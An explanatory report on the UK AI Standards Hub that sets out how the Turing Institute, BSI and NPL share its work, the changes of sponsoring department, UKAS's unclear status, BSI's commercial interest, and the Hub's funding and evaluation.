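# The UK AI Standards Hub: governance, funding and the roles of its partners

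## What the AI Standards Hub is and how it was set up

The AI Standards Hub is a British initiative that helps companies, regulators, researchers and civil society groups follow, use and help write technical standards for artificial intelligence. It opened on 12 October 2022. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, leads the Hub in partnership with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). Central government has supported it from the beginning. Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023) reviewed the Hub's first six months at the government's request, and their report, *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, is the source of much of the public information about how it was run in that period.

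### Standards, measurement and accreditation

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of making or doing something. Under the UK government's *Standardisation* guidance, the drafters must reach consensus and a recognised body must then approve the document. A standard may contain requirements for a product, advice on good practice, or only a vocabulary, so that people in a new field use terms in the same way. Standards are voluntary, which is the main difference between them and regulations. However, a manufacturer who follows certain "designated" standards can claim a presumption that the product meets the matching legal requirements, though evidence can overturn it.

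Standards development organisations write these documents. The two that matter most here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies. BSI is the British member of both. Its committees decide the UK's position on a draft, and BSI then publishes the agreed international text as a British Standard and withdraws any national standard that conflicts with it. Anyone can take part in principle, but consensus takes a long time and small firms struggle to keep attending, as the UK government and its partner institutions conceded in *Standards for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021). Taylor and colleagues quote a civil society interviewee who complained that newcomers get no induction, only "very boring documents". The Hub exists largely to deal with these obstacles to taking part.

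Standard-setting, metrology and accreditation are all parts of what officials call the National Quality Infrastructure. Metrology is the science of measurement, which covers how to measure a thing and how uncertain the result is. NPL maintains the country's primary measurement standards. A standard in this sense is a reference that laboratories use to calibrate their instruments, not a document. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is responsible for accreditation, which means assessing whether the organisations that test, inspect and certify others are competent to do so. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with UKAS records that the government set up the service in 1995.

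ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. At the Hub's launch more than a year earlier, BSI's director-general of standards, Scott Steedman, had singled it out as one of the most important AI standards for business, according to Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub*.

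A company that wants to show its customers that it meets ISO/IEC 42001 arranges its procedures to fit the standard, and a certification body audits them and issues a certificate. A customer who doubts the certifier can ask whether UKAS has accredited it for that work. The standard covers how an organisation runs itself and does not set a method for measuring things like how often an image classifier fails in poor light. To publish a failure rate, the company needs metrology, which provides sound ways to measure the rate and state how far off the figure might be.

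### What the Hub does, and what it does not do

The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four "pillars". The observatory is a set of searchable online libraries, and the main one is a database of AI standards that are published or in preparation. Community and collaboration covers the workshops, events and online forums where people from different sectors discuss standards and work on shared problems. Knowledge and training consists of e-learning modules and live sessions on how standards are developed and how to use them. Research and analysis produces studies of strategic questions, such as gaps in existing standards.

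None of this work involves issuing standards, although several accounts from 2022 suggested otherwise. Robotics & Innovation's *New UK platform aims to shape global AI standards* described an initiative that "aims to devise global technical standards for AI". *UK launches new AI Standards Hub* (2022), a post by the law firm DLA Piper, described the partners as leading the way "in developing standards". Whittaker, a lawyer at another firm, wrote in *UK AI Standards Hub launched as part of UK AI strategy* that BSI and NPL would develop the standards alongside the Turing.

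The mistake is understandable. The government announced the Hub in a press release titled *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, in which the technology minister, Chris Philp, said, "We want the UK to lead the world in developing AI standards." Whittaker was also partly right, since BSI does produce standards, but it does so through its own committees in its separate role as national standards body. Its agreement with the government makes it the sole producer of British Standards, so the Hub cannot issue them.

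The Hub's output in its first six months fits the narrower description. Taylor and colleagues list a database of 346 standards, seven e-learning modules, two research reports and a series of events, but no standard written by the Hub. The closest it came to drafting was recommending that its users respond to four draft standards then open for consultation. It counted 793 clicks from its site to the BSI pages that held the drafts.

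### Three partners with three kinds of tie to the state

The Turing Institute is a registered charity and not part of any ministry, but it depends on public money for its core funding, which comes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a state research funder. The government has given it the role of national institute but does not own it in the way it owns NPL.

BSI dates from 1901, operates under a Royal Charter and is independent of government. It also runs commercial businesses, including certification, training and consultancy. No statute makes it the national standards body, as BSI (2024) acknowledged when it renewed its agreement with the government. Its status rests on that agreement, BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which Steedman and a civil servant from the Department for Business and Trade signed on 16 September 2024. By its own terms, the memorandum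 is not legally binding. The government recognises BSI as the UK's member of ISO, IEC and the two main European bodies, and promises to respect its independence and help fund standards work that the market would not support. In return, BSI has to take account of the public interest and keep government money separate from its commercial businesses. Either side can end the arrangement with at least a year's notice, after consulting the other.

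That text was not yet in force when the Hub began. Throughout 2022 and the pilot, BSI held its status under a memorandum of June 2002. The principle was much the same, since BSI and the government have had an agreement of this kind for over forty years.

NPL is the only one of the three that the state owns outright. It is legally a private company limited by shares, and the Treasury and the national statistics office class it as a public corporation. In 2021 it belonged to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). By May 2025, when NPL and its parent department agreed a new framework document, the sole shareholder was the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (NPL, 2025). The shareholder approves the corporate plan each year, appoints the chair and puts a senior official on the board, but stays out of daily operations.

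The Hub is a partnership between a publicly funded charity, a chartered body with commercial businesses and a state-owned company. UKAS may now be a fourth partner. The Hub's website lists it among "the organisations behind" the initiative but gives no joining date, and the same page still defines the partnership as the original three.

### From strategy to pilot

The idea for the Hub appeared in the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that Boris Johnson's government published in September 2021. *New hub launched to test AI standards*, by the industry body techUK, traced the Hub to the strategy, and NPL called the Hub a "key output" of it. On 12 January 2022 the government announced that it had selected the Turing to lead a pilot, with support from BSI and NPL.

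How it made that selection is unclear. The announcement uses the word "selected" but does not describe a process. Taylor and colleagues, writing in 2023, used "appointed" and gave no further detail. In February 2022 an MP asked what discussions officials had held with industry leaders and academics when designing the Hub. The reply from Philp (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, covered roundtables that the Turing was to lead but nothing earlier. None of these documents mentions a competition, a call for proposals or any criteria.

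In response to the evaluators' questionnaire, the partners said the department had played a crucial role in forming the partnership. That sounds more like officials assembling a team than an existing consortium winning a competition. This one answer is thin evidence, though, and a grant or contract record could settle the question.

The partners spent the set-up period, from January to October 2022, on consultations and scoping work. In March, Philp told Parliament that the pilot should complete its initial activities by the end of the year. The Hub launched on 12 October, with 108 people attending in person and 916 online, and the pilot lasted until March 2023.

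Part of that difference may come from what people counted as the pilot. Ministers were already calling the whole project a pilot in January 2022. At the launch, Computer Weekly wrote that the government had trialled the Hub that January, but the government had only announced it then. Taylor and colleagues count the pilot from the launch, which makes it six months long, and their findings about how the partners worked together mainly concern that period.

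### The changes of sponsoring department

The Hub launched with backing from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Office for AI, the government unit then responsible for AI policy. *AI Standards Hub recently launched by Turing*, a notice from the University of Edinburgh's Bayes Centre, names both.

On 7 February 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over DCMS's digital and AI work, including the Hub. The Office for AI also moved to DSIT and must have kept its name for a time, because an undated NPL page lists both DSIT and the office as supporters of the Hub. The office later became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate. The notice of this change, on the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page, is also undated, so the two pages show only that the office stopped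 being a separate unit some time after February 2023.

DCMS was therefore the sponsor for nearly four months after the launch, and DSIT for less than two months before the pilot ended. Taylor and colleagues write in their evaluation that DSIT "spearheaded" the creation of the Hub and provided its seed funding, but DSIT did not exist when the government announced the Hub or when the Hub opened. Their introduction names DCMS once, as the department under whose direction the work began, and adds that it is "now" DSIT. The evaluation does not mention DCMS again.

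The shorthand is harmless for most purposes, because the work and probably many of the staff carried over. In a review of its first year, the AI Standards Hub described the DCMS representatives who spoke at the launch as "now in" the new department. But the change of department matters when reading DSIT's evidence to the evaluators, because its remarks on how the Hub was set up concern decisions made under another ministry. DSIT began its survey of the Hub's users on 15 February 2023, eight days after the department was created.

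DSIT lasted a little over three years. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital matters went back to DCMS, and responsibility for AI went to the centre of government, according to Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. AI strategy specifically moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

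The Hub could plausibly fall under any of the three, and the fact sheet mentions neither it nor NPL. Two weeks after the announcement, a Commons committee was still asking where DSIT's teams would go, Times Higher Education reported in *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. The Hub's website still lists DSIT as its government supporter, and NPL's *Corporate information* page still lists DSIT as NPL's owner.

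BSI's position is clearer because its sponsor, the Department for Business and Trade, survived the reorganisation, taking on science and innovation to become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If NPL moves there with the rest of the science portfolio, one department will again own NPL and manage the government's relations with BSI, as BEIS did in 2021. That department would not be responsible for AI strategy, the policy from which the Hub came.

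## What the Turing Institute, BSI and NPL each do

### The Turing as lead partner

As lead partner, the Turing was mainly a coordinator. During the pilot it organised the three partners' joint work, communicated with the department on their behalf, and sent it BSI's and NPL's parts of the monitoring reports. It also contributed its own research on how organisations apply AI and what this means for society. Taylor and colleagues do not mention any power for the Turing to overrule BSI or NPL.

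The Turing is also the Hub's legal home. The AI Standards Hub's *Terms and conditions* (2022) are an agreement between the Turing and the website's users. The AI Standards Hub's *Privacy Notice* (2024) describes the Hub as "a project based at The Alan Turing Institute" and names the Turing as the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for users' personal data. In January 2022, Adrian Smith, then the Turing's chief executive, told Computer Weekly he was delighted to see the institute "identified as the home" of the initiative. Because the Turing runs the user accounts, the forums and the mailing list, it has more practical control than the word "coordinator" suggests. It has also represented the Hub internationally. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), a project page for that year's AI Action Summit, lists the Turing as acting "on behalf of" the Hub.

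Some official descriptions say that all three partners lead the Hub, including DSIT's web page *AI Standards Hub*, which accompanies the pilot evaluation, and the contract notice for the second evaluation, reproduced in Stotles' *AI Standards Hub Evaluation (Phase 2)*. This seems more likely to be loose wording than a sign of a more equal arrangement after the pilot, because DSIT's page is about the pilot itself, when the Turing was certainly the lead partner.

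### What BSI, NPL and the department contributed

When the UK government announced the pilot, it said only that BSI and NPL would share their expertise in "developing standards and research". According to the evaluation, BSI supplied knowledge of how standards bodies work and could put people in touch with its committees. During the pilot, it tried to get newcomers to send comments to ART/1, its committee on artificial intelligence.

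That access matters because a small firm's objection to a definition in a Hub workshop has no influence until someone takes it to the committee. If ART/1 accepts the objection, it can become part of the British comments to ISO and IEC. Taylor and colleagues call BSI's effort innovative, but they do not record how many newcomers commented or whether any draft changed as a result.

NPL specialises in measurement, and in particular in how much confidence a test result deserves. If an AI system labels 90 out of 100 medical scans correctly, its test accuracy is 90%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. A buyer comparing it with a system that scored 87% would need to know that range. One of the pilot's six workshops introduced measurement and uncertainty quantification for trustworthy AI. The topic suggests that NPL led it, but the evaluation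 credits the pilot's events to all three partners jointly.

The programme of the Hub's summit in Glasgow in March 2026 gives a firmer idea of who does what. It listed two NPL scientists on a panel about how different countries test AI systems: Paul Duncan and Stacie Hoffmann, who runs NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement. Two more NPL staff spoke in a session that gathered evidence on AI assurance, which means checking that a system performs as it should and showing this to others. BSI's staff appeared in sessions on healthcare and on teaching workers about standards, and the Turing's in sessions on risk management and autonomous transport. The division is not strict. The Turing specialised in the social effects of AI during the pilot, but the only speaker from a Hub partner in the session on human rights was BSI's Sahar Danesh.

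The department set the Hub's strategic direction and tied its work to government policy. It also led contact with ministers and promoted the Hub within government. Abroad, the department helped with introductions to other governments, while the partners dealt with bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Standards Council of Canada.

The partners did much of the pilot's work jointly. They ran a forum for regulators, after regulators said in a survey and two roundtables that they had little time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. The forum met three times and grew from 21 participants to 71, drawn from 25 regulatory bodies.

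### How the partners coordinated their work

The partners organised themselves into four workstreams: research, communication, funding and overall management. Only research is also one of the Hub's four pillars, which describe what it offers the public. The partners kept in touch day to day through a shared Microsoft Teams channel, email, and scheduled and ad hoc meetings. Taylor and colleagues conclude that this worked well and built trust, though the partners wanted better coordination of event dates.

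How the partners took decisions is much less clear. The evaluators asked each partner which activities it had led, but did not publish the answers partner by partner. They do not say, for example, who ran the funding workstream or what happened when two partners disagreed. Three organisations that meet often and get on well may not need a voting rule, but they might if money ran short and one partner's activities had to be cut.

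The partners reported that working together during the pilot had given them "a better understanding of the skills and knowledge" each brought, and that they had refined their contributions accordingly. The evaluation gives no example of a task that moved from one partner to another.

One of the partners and one of the Hub's users said that signing formal partnership agreements had been slow, which the evaluators attributed to the Hub's complex legal structure. The user's complaint suggests that the delay affected agreements with outside bodies. A likely reason is that the Hub seems to have no legal personality of its own, so an organisation that wanted to work with it would have to sign with the Turing or with several partners at once, each with its own lawyers.

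The phrase "complex legal structure" implies that contracts of some kind bind the three partners, but there is no public record of a partnership agreement. Taylor and colleagues don't mention a steering group or a board in their written account either. One person they quote wanted the Hub to adopt "structured governance oversight mechanisms", which suggests that no board was already doing that job, although an outsider might not have known of one.

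Florian Ostmann, the Turing's director of AI governance and regulatory innovation, led the work on the Hub at the Turing, the lead partner. He was the closest thing the Hub had to a director, but BSI's and NPL's staff did not necessarily report to him.

### BSI's commercial interest

BSI makes money from AI standards, which the Hub promotes. It sells copies of standards and certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for that work. Its press release, carried by ITWeb as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), referred to "a growing audit market". BSI's competitors in this market include LRQA, which is not a Hub partner and has since won UKAS accreditation for the same standard.

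If the Hub persuades companies that AI standards matter, some will buy certificates, and they will know BSI better than LRQA. The pilot also included a workshop for certification bodies on ISO/IEC 42001, months before the standard came out. A partner that helps plan such an event could learn what its competitors intend, but the event also gave those competitors an early look at the standard. Taylor and colleagues report that joint workshops with certification bodies let people get involved sooner than usual.

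During the six-month pilot, visitors to the Hub's website clicked through to BSI's site 793 times. These clicks are weak evidence of a commercial advantage for BSI, because they led to drafts open for comment. The Hub's site had about 15,100 visitors in that period, or roughly 19 for every click. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of these people commented on a draft or later bought something from BSI.

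Those links would also have led to BSI no matter who ran the Hub, because anyone in Britain who wants to influence an international draft through the national committee has to deal with BSI. A Hub without BSI could have explained how the committees work, but would have had to ask BSI to admit people to them.

This is a good argument for having the national standards body as a partner, but not for having a certifier as one, since BSI could have done all of its work for the Hub without auditing companies. The concern is therefore how well BSI keeps its standards work separate from its certification work.

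Two existing rules slightly limit how much BSI's commercial businesses can benefit from the AI Standards Hub. BSI's agreement with the government obliges it to keep public money separate from those businesses, which should prevent a direct subsidy but does not cover free publicity. The Hub also allows the Turing to share only anonymous, aggregated figures with the other partners, apart from the data they need to administer a joint event, so BSI's sales staff should not have a list of everyone who has signed up to learn about AI standards.

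The Hub's reputation for neutrality seems to have come partly from its link with the government. According to the partners, the department's promotion helped it gain recognition as a "commercially neutral" initiative. The evaluation also includes a suggestion that the Hub openly commit to commercial neutrality, among other values, so it had probably not done so by 2023. Taylor and colleagues do not discuss BSI's certification business. There is no public evidence that BSI has exploited its position, but it has an obvious incentive to do so, and publishing a rule on how the Hub may refer users to certifiers would take little effort.

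### Whether UKAS is a partner

The status of UKAS is relevant to the same concern because UKAS decides whether BSI and its rivals are competent to certify. The best evidence that UKAS has become a partner is the Hub's programme for the 2026 summit. The Hub billed the opening as a welcome from "the AI Standards Hub partners", with a speaker each from NPL, UKAS, the Turing and BSI, and named the same four as its "partner organisations" for the closing panel.

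Other evidence suggests that UKAS is not a partner. The AI Standards Hub lists UKAS among the organisations behind it, but in May 2026 the page with that list still mentioned only three partners. The list also includes DSIT, which is the Hub's sponsor. In *AI Standards Hub Global Summit 2026*, a notice inviting people to the Glasgow event, UKAS promised only that members of its external affairs team would be there to answer questions. UKAS did not claim to be a partner or a host.

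The co-hosts did not count UKAS among themselves either. Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, wrote in *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* that it had held the summit with the Turing, BSI, NPL and "four other summit partners". The Hub named five outside organisations as co-organisers: Partnership on AI, the OECD, the UN human rights office, The Data Lab and Responsible Ai UK. The last four match the number of other partners Partnership on AI gave.

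People connected with the Hub have used the word "partner" loosely. In January 2022 NPL's *Establishment of new AI Standards Hub pilot* described the Turing as leading the pilot in partnership with NPL, BSI, DCMS and the Office for AI. The privacy notice of November 2024 lists DSIT, BSI and NPL as partners, but not UKAS. The Hub listed Matt Gantley, the chief executive of UKAS, as a speaker at its first summit in March 2025, but it also listed the heads of many other organisations, so this does not show that UKAS is a partner.

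UKAS most likely took on some partner-like role between November 2024 and March 2026. There is no public record of the date or the terms, so its formal status is unclear.

A good reason to include UKAS is that the Hub would then cover accreditation as well as standards and measurement. But UKAS would be running a joint project with BSI, a certifier whose impartiality it has to assess, and BSI's competitors might reasonably object. There is no sign of favouritism so far. UKAS says it accredited BSI after a detailed assessment during and after a pilot scheme, and it has also accredited LRQA.

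### The Turing's change of mission

The Turing's role as lead partner looks less secure than it did in 2022. In July 2025 the technology secretary wrote to the chair of the institute's trustees, proposing that it shift its focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", which broadly means technology the country can rely on without depending on foreign suppliers. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, described the letter that November in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces. She had been asked how the government would protect the institute's other research from the effects of a new cyber-defence programme, and she gave no assurance that it would do so.

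Lloyd listed the three "grand challenges" in the Turing's existing strategy: defence and national security, health, and the environment. Standards and AI governance are not among them. The strategy was in place by 2024, so the Hub was already outside the institute's headline priorities before the minister's letter.

There were also doubts about the Turing's public policy programme, where at least one of the Turing staff who work on the Hub is based. In September 2025 a parliamentary question raised the possibility that the programme would close, because both co-directors had left. The minister, Lord Vallance, replied that the Turing was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects and, as an independent organisation, was handling the matter internally. In his answer, also on Parallel Parliament, he did not say whether the programme would close. In March 2026 the Hub's summit page still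 described Arcangelo Leone De Castris, a research manager at the Turing, as working in the programme and "supporting the development of the AI Standards Hub".

The Turing's main public funder has taken a similar position to the minister. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research money, found that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported that its panel had called for a single-purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The institute was to draw up a plan by September 2026 under a new chief executive.

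George Williamson now has that job. He has argued that Britain needs its own AI so that foreign suppliers cannot cut off its access (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). By the end of November, a further review had found the institute on the right trajectory (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*).

Neither minister's answer mentions the Hub, nor does UKRI's summary of its review. Some of the Hub's work would suit the Turing's new mission. The Glasgow summit included a workshop on protecting AI in critical national infrastructure, built around a forthcoming security standard, and the Turing has launched a mission on critical infrastructure under its defence heading. A security institute would probably find it harder to justify helping a charity comment on a draft standard about transparency, which is closer to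 the Hub's original purpose.

A change of lead partner would be awkward but possible. The Turing would have to hand over the website, user accounts and mailing list, or keep running them for someone else. The AI Standards Hub's 2022 terms allow it to transfer its rights and obligations to another organisation, but this is a common clause and does not suggest that a transfer is planned.

There is no public sign that the Turing has withdrawn. In May 2026 the Hub's website still named it first among the partners. Chris Nathan, a policy fellow, spoke for the Turing at the opening of the Glasgow summit, and Adam Sobey, one of its mission directors, joined the closing panel. It is unclear who leads the Turing's work on the Hub. Ostmann had moved to the London School of Economics by the time of the summit, and the Hub named no successor. The summit programme did not describe Nathan or Sobey as the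 Hub's head.

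## Who pays for the Hub, and for how long

The government provided about £1.3 million to start the AI Standards Hub, the only known public figure for its funding. Taylor and colleagues call this seed funding, which gets an initiative started and carries no promise of more. A continuing grant would cover annual running costs. The three partners also made in-kind contributions of staff time, facilities or services instead of cash. Earned income, such as training fees, is another possible source.

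The Hub had seed funding and in-kind contributions during the pilot. It probably received more government money afterwards, but there is no public record of the amount or the terms. There is also no sign that it earned income. Taylor and colleagues discussed charging users as something the Hub might start to do, which suggests it did not charge them during the pilot.

### The £1.3 million and the partners' contributions

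The £1.3 million probably came from DCMS, the sponsor until February 2023, although the evaluation attributes it to DSIT. 360Giving's *THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, a summary of published data on grants to the institute, lists nine from DCMS. The largest was for £1,254,010, which rounds to £1.3 million. The other eight total only £420,072, so if DCMS paid for the pilot through a single grant to the Turing, it was almost certainly this one. This is an inference, because the summary does not give the purpose of any grant.

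If it is right, the Turing received the money and would have had to pass on any part meant for BSI and NPL. That would fit its role as the partners' link to the department. No public breakdown shows how the three divided the money.

It is also unclear which months the £1.3 million covered. Taylor and colleagues write that it was for the "pilot phase", which they date from October 2022. But the partners had already spent nine months consulting people and preparing the launch. The department could have paid for that work out of the same £1.3 million, or the partners could have paid for it out of their own budgets.

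The evaluation calls the in-kind contributions "substantive" but puts no value on them. The Hub therefore cost more than the £1.3 million the government paid. If the partners' staff time was worth £700,000, for example, the pilot cost £2 million in total. Anyone thinking of taking over the government's share would need to know what the partners' contributions were worth and whether they meant to continue them.

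### Planning six months at a time

The partners told the evaluators that the pilot's six-month length, and uncertainty about what would follow it, had limited their ability to set long-term goals. This is a bigger problem for standards work than for most activities because standards take a long time to develop. ISO/IEC 42001, the subject of one of the pilot's workshops, was published nine months after the pilot ended. If the Hub persuades a charity to comment on a draft but has only a month of funding left, it cannot promise that it will still be operating when the committee replies.

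The department, by contrast, wanted the partners to deal with "the risk of underspending". A short funding cycle can leave partners anxious for money and still cause them to underspend. Government budgets usually run to 31 March, and the pilot ended that month. If a partner had £30,000 to employ a researcher for the six months and took three months to recruit one, half of the money would be left over at the end, even though the partner would have liked to keep the researcher on.

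Taylor and colleagues do not report whether the Hub underspent. The department might have struggled to tell at the time, because two partners had sent it estimates instead of actual costs. A longer grant would have made late recruitment less of a problem, but only if the department had let the partners carry money over between years.

### The disagreement over later funding

The partners and the department agreed that the Hub needed a long-term funding model but disagreed about whether the government should be part of it. All three partners wanted the department to stay involved and keep helping to fund the Hub. The department wanted a model that did not rely on government support, and had encouraged the partners to find a variety of funders and take "full partner ownership" of the Hub. Ownership here seems to mean responsibility for raising the money, since the partners were already running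 the Hub.

The department argued that a wider range of funders would give the Hub legitimacy and relieve pressure on public spending in a difficult economy. The effect on legitimacy would depend on who the funders were. A dozen modest contributions from universities, charities and firms would probably add to it, but one large AI developer paying half the budget would not. An interviewee from the private sector had praised the Hub for involving more than "just Big Tech", and the Hub could lose that reputation if it had a dominant sponsor.

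The saving to the public might also be smaller than it looks. The Turing and NPL both receive a lot of government money, so if they paid for the Hub, some of the cost would move from one public budget to another. BSI has commercial businesses to draw on, but the more it paid, the harder it would be to keep the Hub separate from its certification work.

Taylor and colleagues report that the partners argued for further government funding on the grounds that the department had set up the Hub and paid for its start. This argument is weak, because seed funding comes with no promise of more. A better argument would have been that the Hub is meant to help small firms and civil society groups take part in standards work, and that they are the users least able to pay for it. It is reasonable to expect the government to meet some of the cost if it wants them to take part.

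Taylor and colleagues recommended spending the next six months planning for the following two to three years, including other sources of income to make the Hub less reliant on government. They suggested that the Hub might hire fundraising specialists. If the department meant to stop paying, it should work out an exit strategy with the partners. Alternatively, it could become a formal partner and pay part of the cost. They did not choose between these options.

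That last option is a compromise, because the partners would keep some government money and the department would no longer be the only cash funder. But a ministry would then belong to a body that the department had praised for its independence from government.

The evaluation report is dated 3 July 2023, so the six months would have ended in early January 2024. There is no public record of a plan, or of which option the department chose.

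### How charging users could change the Hub

Taylor and colleagues warned that if the Hub raised money from its users, it might have to adjust its strategy to suit them. Suppose it charged £400 for a course on AI management systems. A software company could pay from its training budget, but a charity with five staff would probably stay away. The Hub would then have good reason to ask the software company what it wanted from the next courses.

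During the pilot, private-sector users were the largest group on the platform, at 35.8%. Those who answered the department's survey were most interested in training, one of the easiest things to sell, but the survey had only 29 responses in all. The partners had suggested a skills certificate in AI standards, which companies might well pay for too.

Other ideas from the pilot would cost money and bring none in. The partners reported that few civil society groups were taking part and that interest was concentrated around London. They proposed training to help civil society contribute, events in other cities with travel costs reimbursed, and more funding for community projects. If the Hub had to rely on fees, it would probably cut these first.

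The Hub could charge companies for its courses and let charities attend free. That would protect access, but the Hub would have to sell enough places to companies to pay for everyone else, so companies would strongly influence which subjects it taught.

### What the government paid after March 2023

Taylor and colleagues finished their report three months after the pilot ended, but they still listed post-pilot funding as something for the partners and the department to settle. They did not explain who was paying for the Hub in the meantime.

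The department continued to support the Hub in some way. In August 2025 a notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), described the Hub as "supported by" DSIT. The notice was for a second evaluation, costing £49,860, and its title, as given in Stotles' *PS25136*, sets the period as April 2023 to March 2025. The department is unlikely to have commissioned a review of two years it had not helped to fund, but "supported" could refer to the introductions and publicity that it also provided during the pilot.

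The grants data do not show who pays for the Hub or for how long. 360Giving lists 29 grants from DSIT to the Turing, worth £39.9 million in total, and the most recent grant to the Turing from any funder is dated 16 May 2024. The Hub cannot have received more than a small part of the £39.9 million. The largest DSIT grant, £18 million, equals the first year of the Turing's core grant, so the data seem to include general funding for the institute. One or more of the other 28 grants could be for the Hub.

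DSIT's spending data have a similar weakness. Its monthly lists of payments over £25,000 give the supplier and a budget heading, but often no specific project. In September 2024 it made two payments of £1,383,167.67 to NPL under the heading "NPL Digital", and the list doesn't show whether any of this paid for work on the Hub. In March 2025 DSIT paid £45,937.50 from a budget for digital standards to Oxford Information Labs, the consultancy that had carried out the first evaluation. This payment is listed as "consultancy expenditure", with no description of the work. A payment to the Turing for the Hub could be just as hard to recognise.

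The most useful evidence is the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25*, which has no separate line for the Hub but lists the Turing's grants to BSI Standards Limited and NPL Management Limited. These grants totalled just under £1.1 million over the two years from April 2023 to March 2025.

At least part of this money was probably for the Hub, because BSI and NPL are the Turing's two partners in it, both received money in both years, and the amounts changed fairly little. But the accounts do not give the purpose of the grants, and BSI and NPL might have joined other Turing programmes, such as BridgeAI, a government-funded scheme to spread the use of AI in industries like construction and farming. Even if all of the £1.1 million was for the Hub, it would not be the whole budget, because it leaves out the Turing's own costs. The figure also does not show where the Turing got the money.

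Ministers have not given a figure for the Hub when asked about the Turing's funding. In a Lords debate on 19 May 2025, Lord Vallance mentioned the Hub as one of the things the Turing "has", but did not say what it cost (Hansard, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). That September a peer asked him how the institute was performing against its £100 million funding agreement. His written answer, on Parallel Parliament, discussed the Turing's reforms but not the Hub.

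| Period | Public figure for Hub funding | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to March 2023 | About £1.3 million in seed funding, which may cover only the last six months | In-kind contributions of unknown value |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | None | Turing grants of £296,666 to BSI and £231,407 to NPL, purpose not stated |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | None | Turing grants of £287,167 to BSI and £278,959 to NPL, purpose not stated |
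| April 2025 to March 2026 | None | Procurement notice of August 2025 describes the Hub as supported by DSIT |
| Since April 2026 | None | No public record of a grant or contract for the Hub |

### The Turing's core grant

The Turing's core grant is easily confused with the Hub's funding, but it is much larger than anything the Hub is known to have received. In May 2024 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, awarded the institute £100 million for the five years from April 2024 to March 2029. Vallance described the grant as £20 million a year, which is the average. According to the Alan Turing Institute, it started at £18 million in 2024-25 and rises by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028-29.

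This money is for the whole institute, including the rent on its space at the British Library. Some of it may pay the salaries of staff who work on the Hub, but that would be a contribution from the Turing, which could spend the money on something else.

The Turing is not in a good position to replace government funding if the Hub loses it. The institute and its trading subsidiary ran a deficit of £9.2 million in 2024-25, which they covered from reserves. That year the institute reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them as it narrowed its mission. It forecasts a return to surplus, but intends to invest any surplus in new science and innovation.

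### NPL's Centre for AI Measurement

In January 2026 the department made a much longer commitment to NPL, one of the Hub's partners, for separate work. It signed a contract for NPL to set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which will develop ways of testing AI systems and help companies create products and services for AI assurance. The contract runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, gives its value as £10.5 million before VAT, or £12.6 million with it.

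This was a direct award, so other organisations did not compete for it. The department justified it on the grounds that there was no competition for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative to NPL. The contract also sets targets, including at least three research outputs a year.

The contract is worth about £2.6 million a year before VAT. The Hub's £1.3 million works out to the same annual rate if it paid only for the six-month pilot, or about £1.1 million a year if it also covered the set-up period, counted from the announcement on 12 January 2022.

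Comparing the two rates does not show how much the government values the Hub relative to the Centre. The Centre's contract pays one laboratory to run a research programme, while the Hub's money helped three organisations run a website, events and training. The Hub's figure also leaves out the partners' in-kind contributions, and prices rose between 2022 and 2026. Most importantly, the Hub's figure covers only the pilot, so it cannot show whether the Hub now receives more or less than the Centre. There is no evidence that the department took money from the Hub to pay for the Centre.

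The Centre's work overlaps with the Hub's, because the Centre has to coordinate knowledge sharing among people who work on AI assurance and with international partners. NPL therefore has money for some work of this kind until March 2030, whatever happens to the Hub. The Hub's own funding has no public end date.

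## Reporting, evaluation and independence from government

An organisation that spends public money can account for it through monitoring, evaluation and governance oversight. Monitoring means sending the funder regular reports on the organisation's activities and spending. An evaluation is a judgement of what the work achieved. Governance oversight requires a body, such as a board, that can question the strategy and insist on changes.

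If the Hub held a workshop on a draft standard, a monitoring report would record that 40 people came and that it cost £3,000. An evaluator would try to find out whether any attendees went on to comment on the draft, and whether they would have done so without the workshop. A board could ask why the Hub was spending money on that standard.

The pilot was monitored and evaluated, but there is no public record of a separate oversight body. The department did part of that job by checking the partners' progress against agreed outcomes. But it had also helped form the partnership and set its strategic direction, so it was badly placed to question either.

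### The six monitoring reports

BSI and NPL sent their information to the Turing, which combined it with its own and passed it to the department. The partners completed six reports during the six-month pilot. The reports were for internal use, and there are no known public copies.

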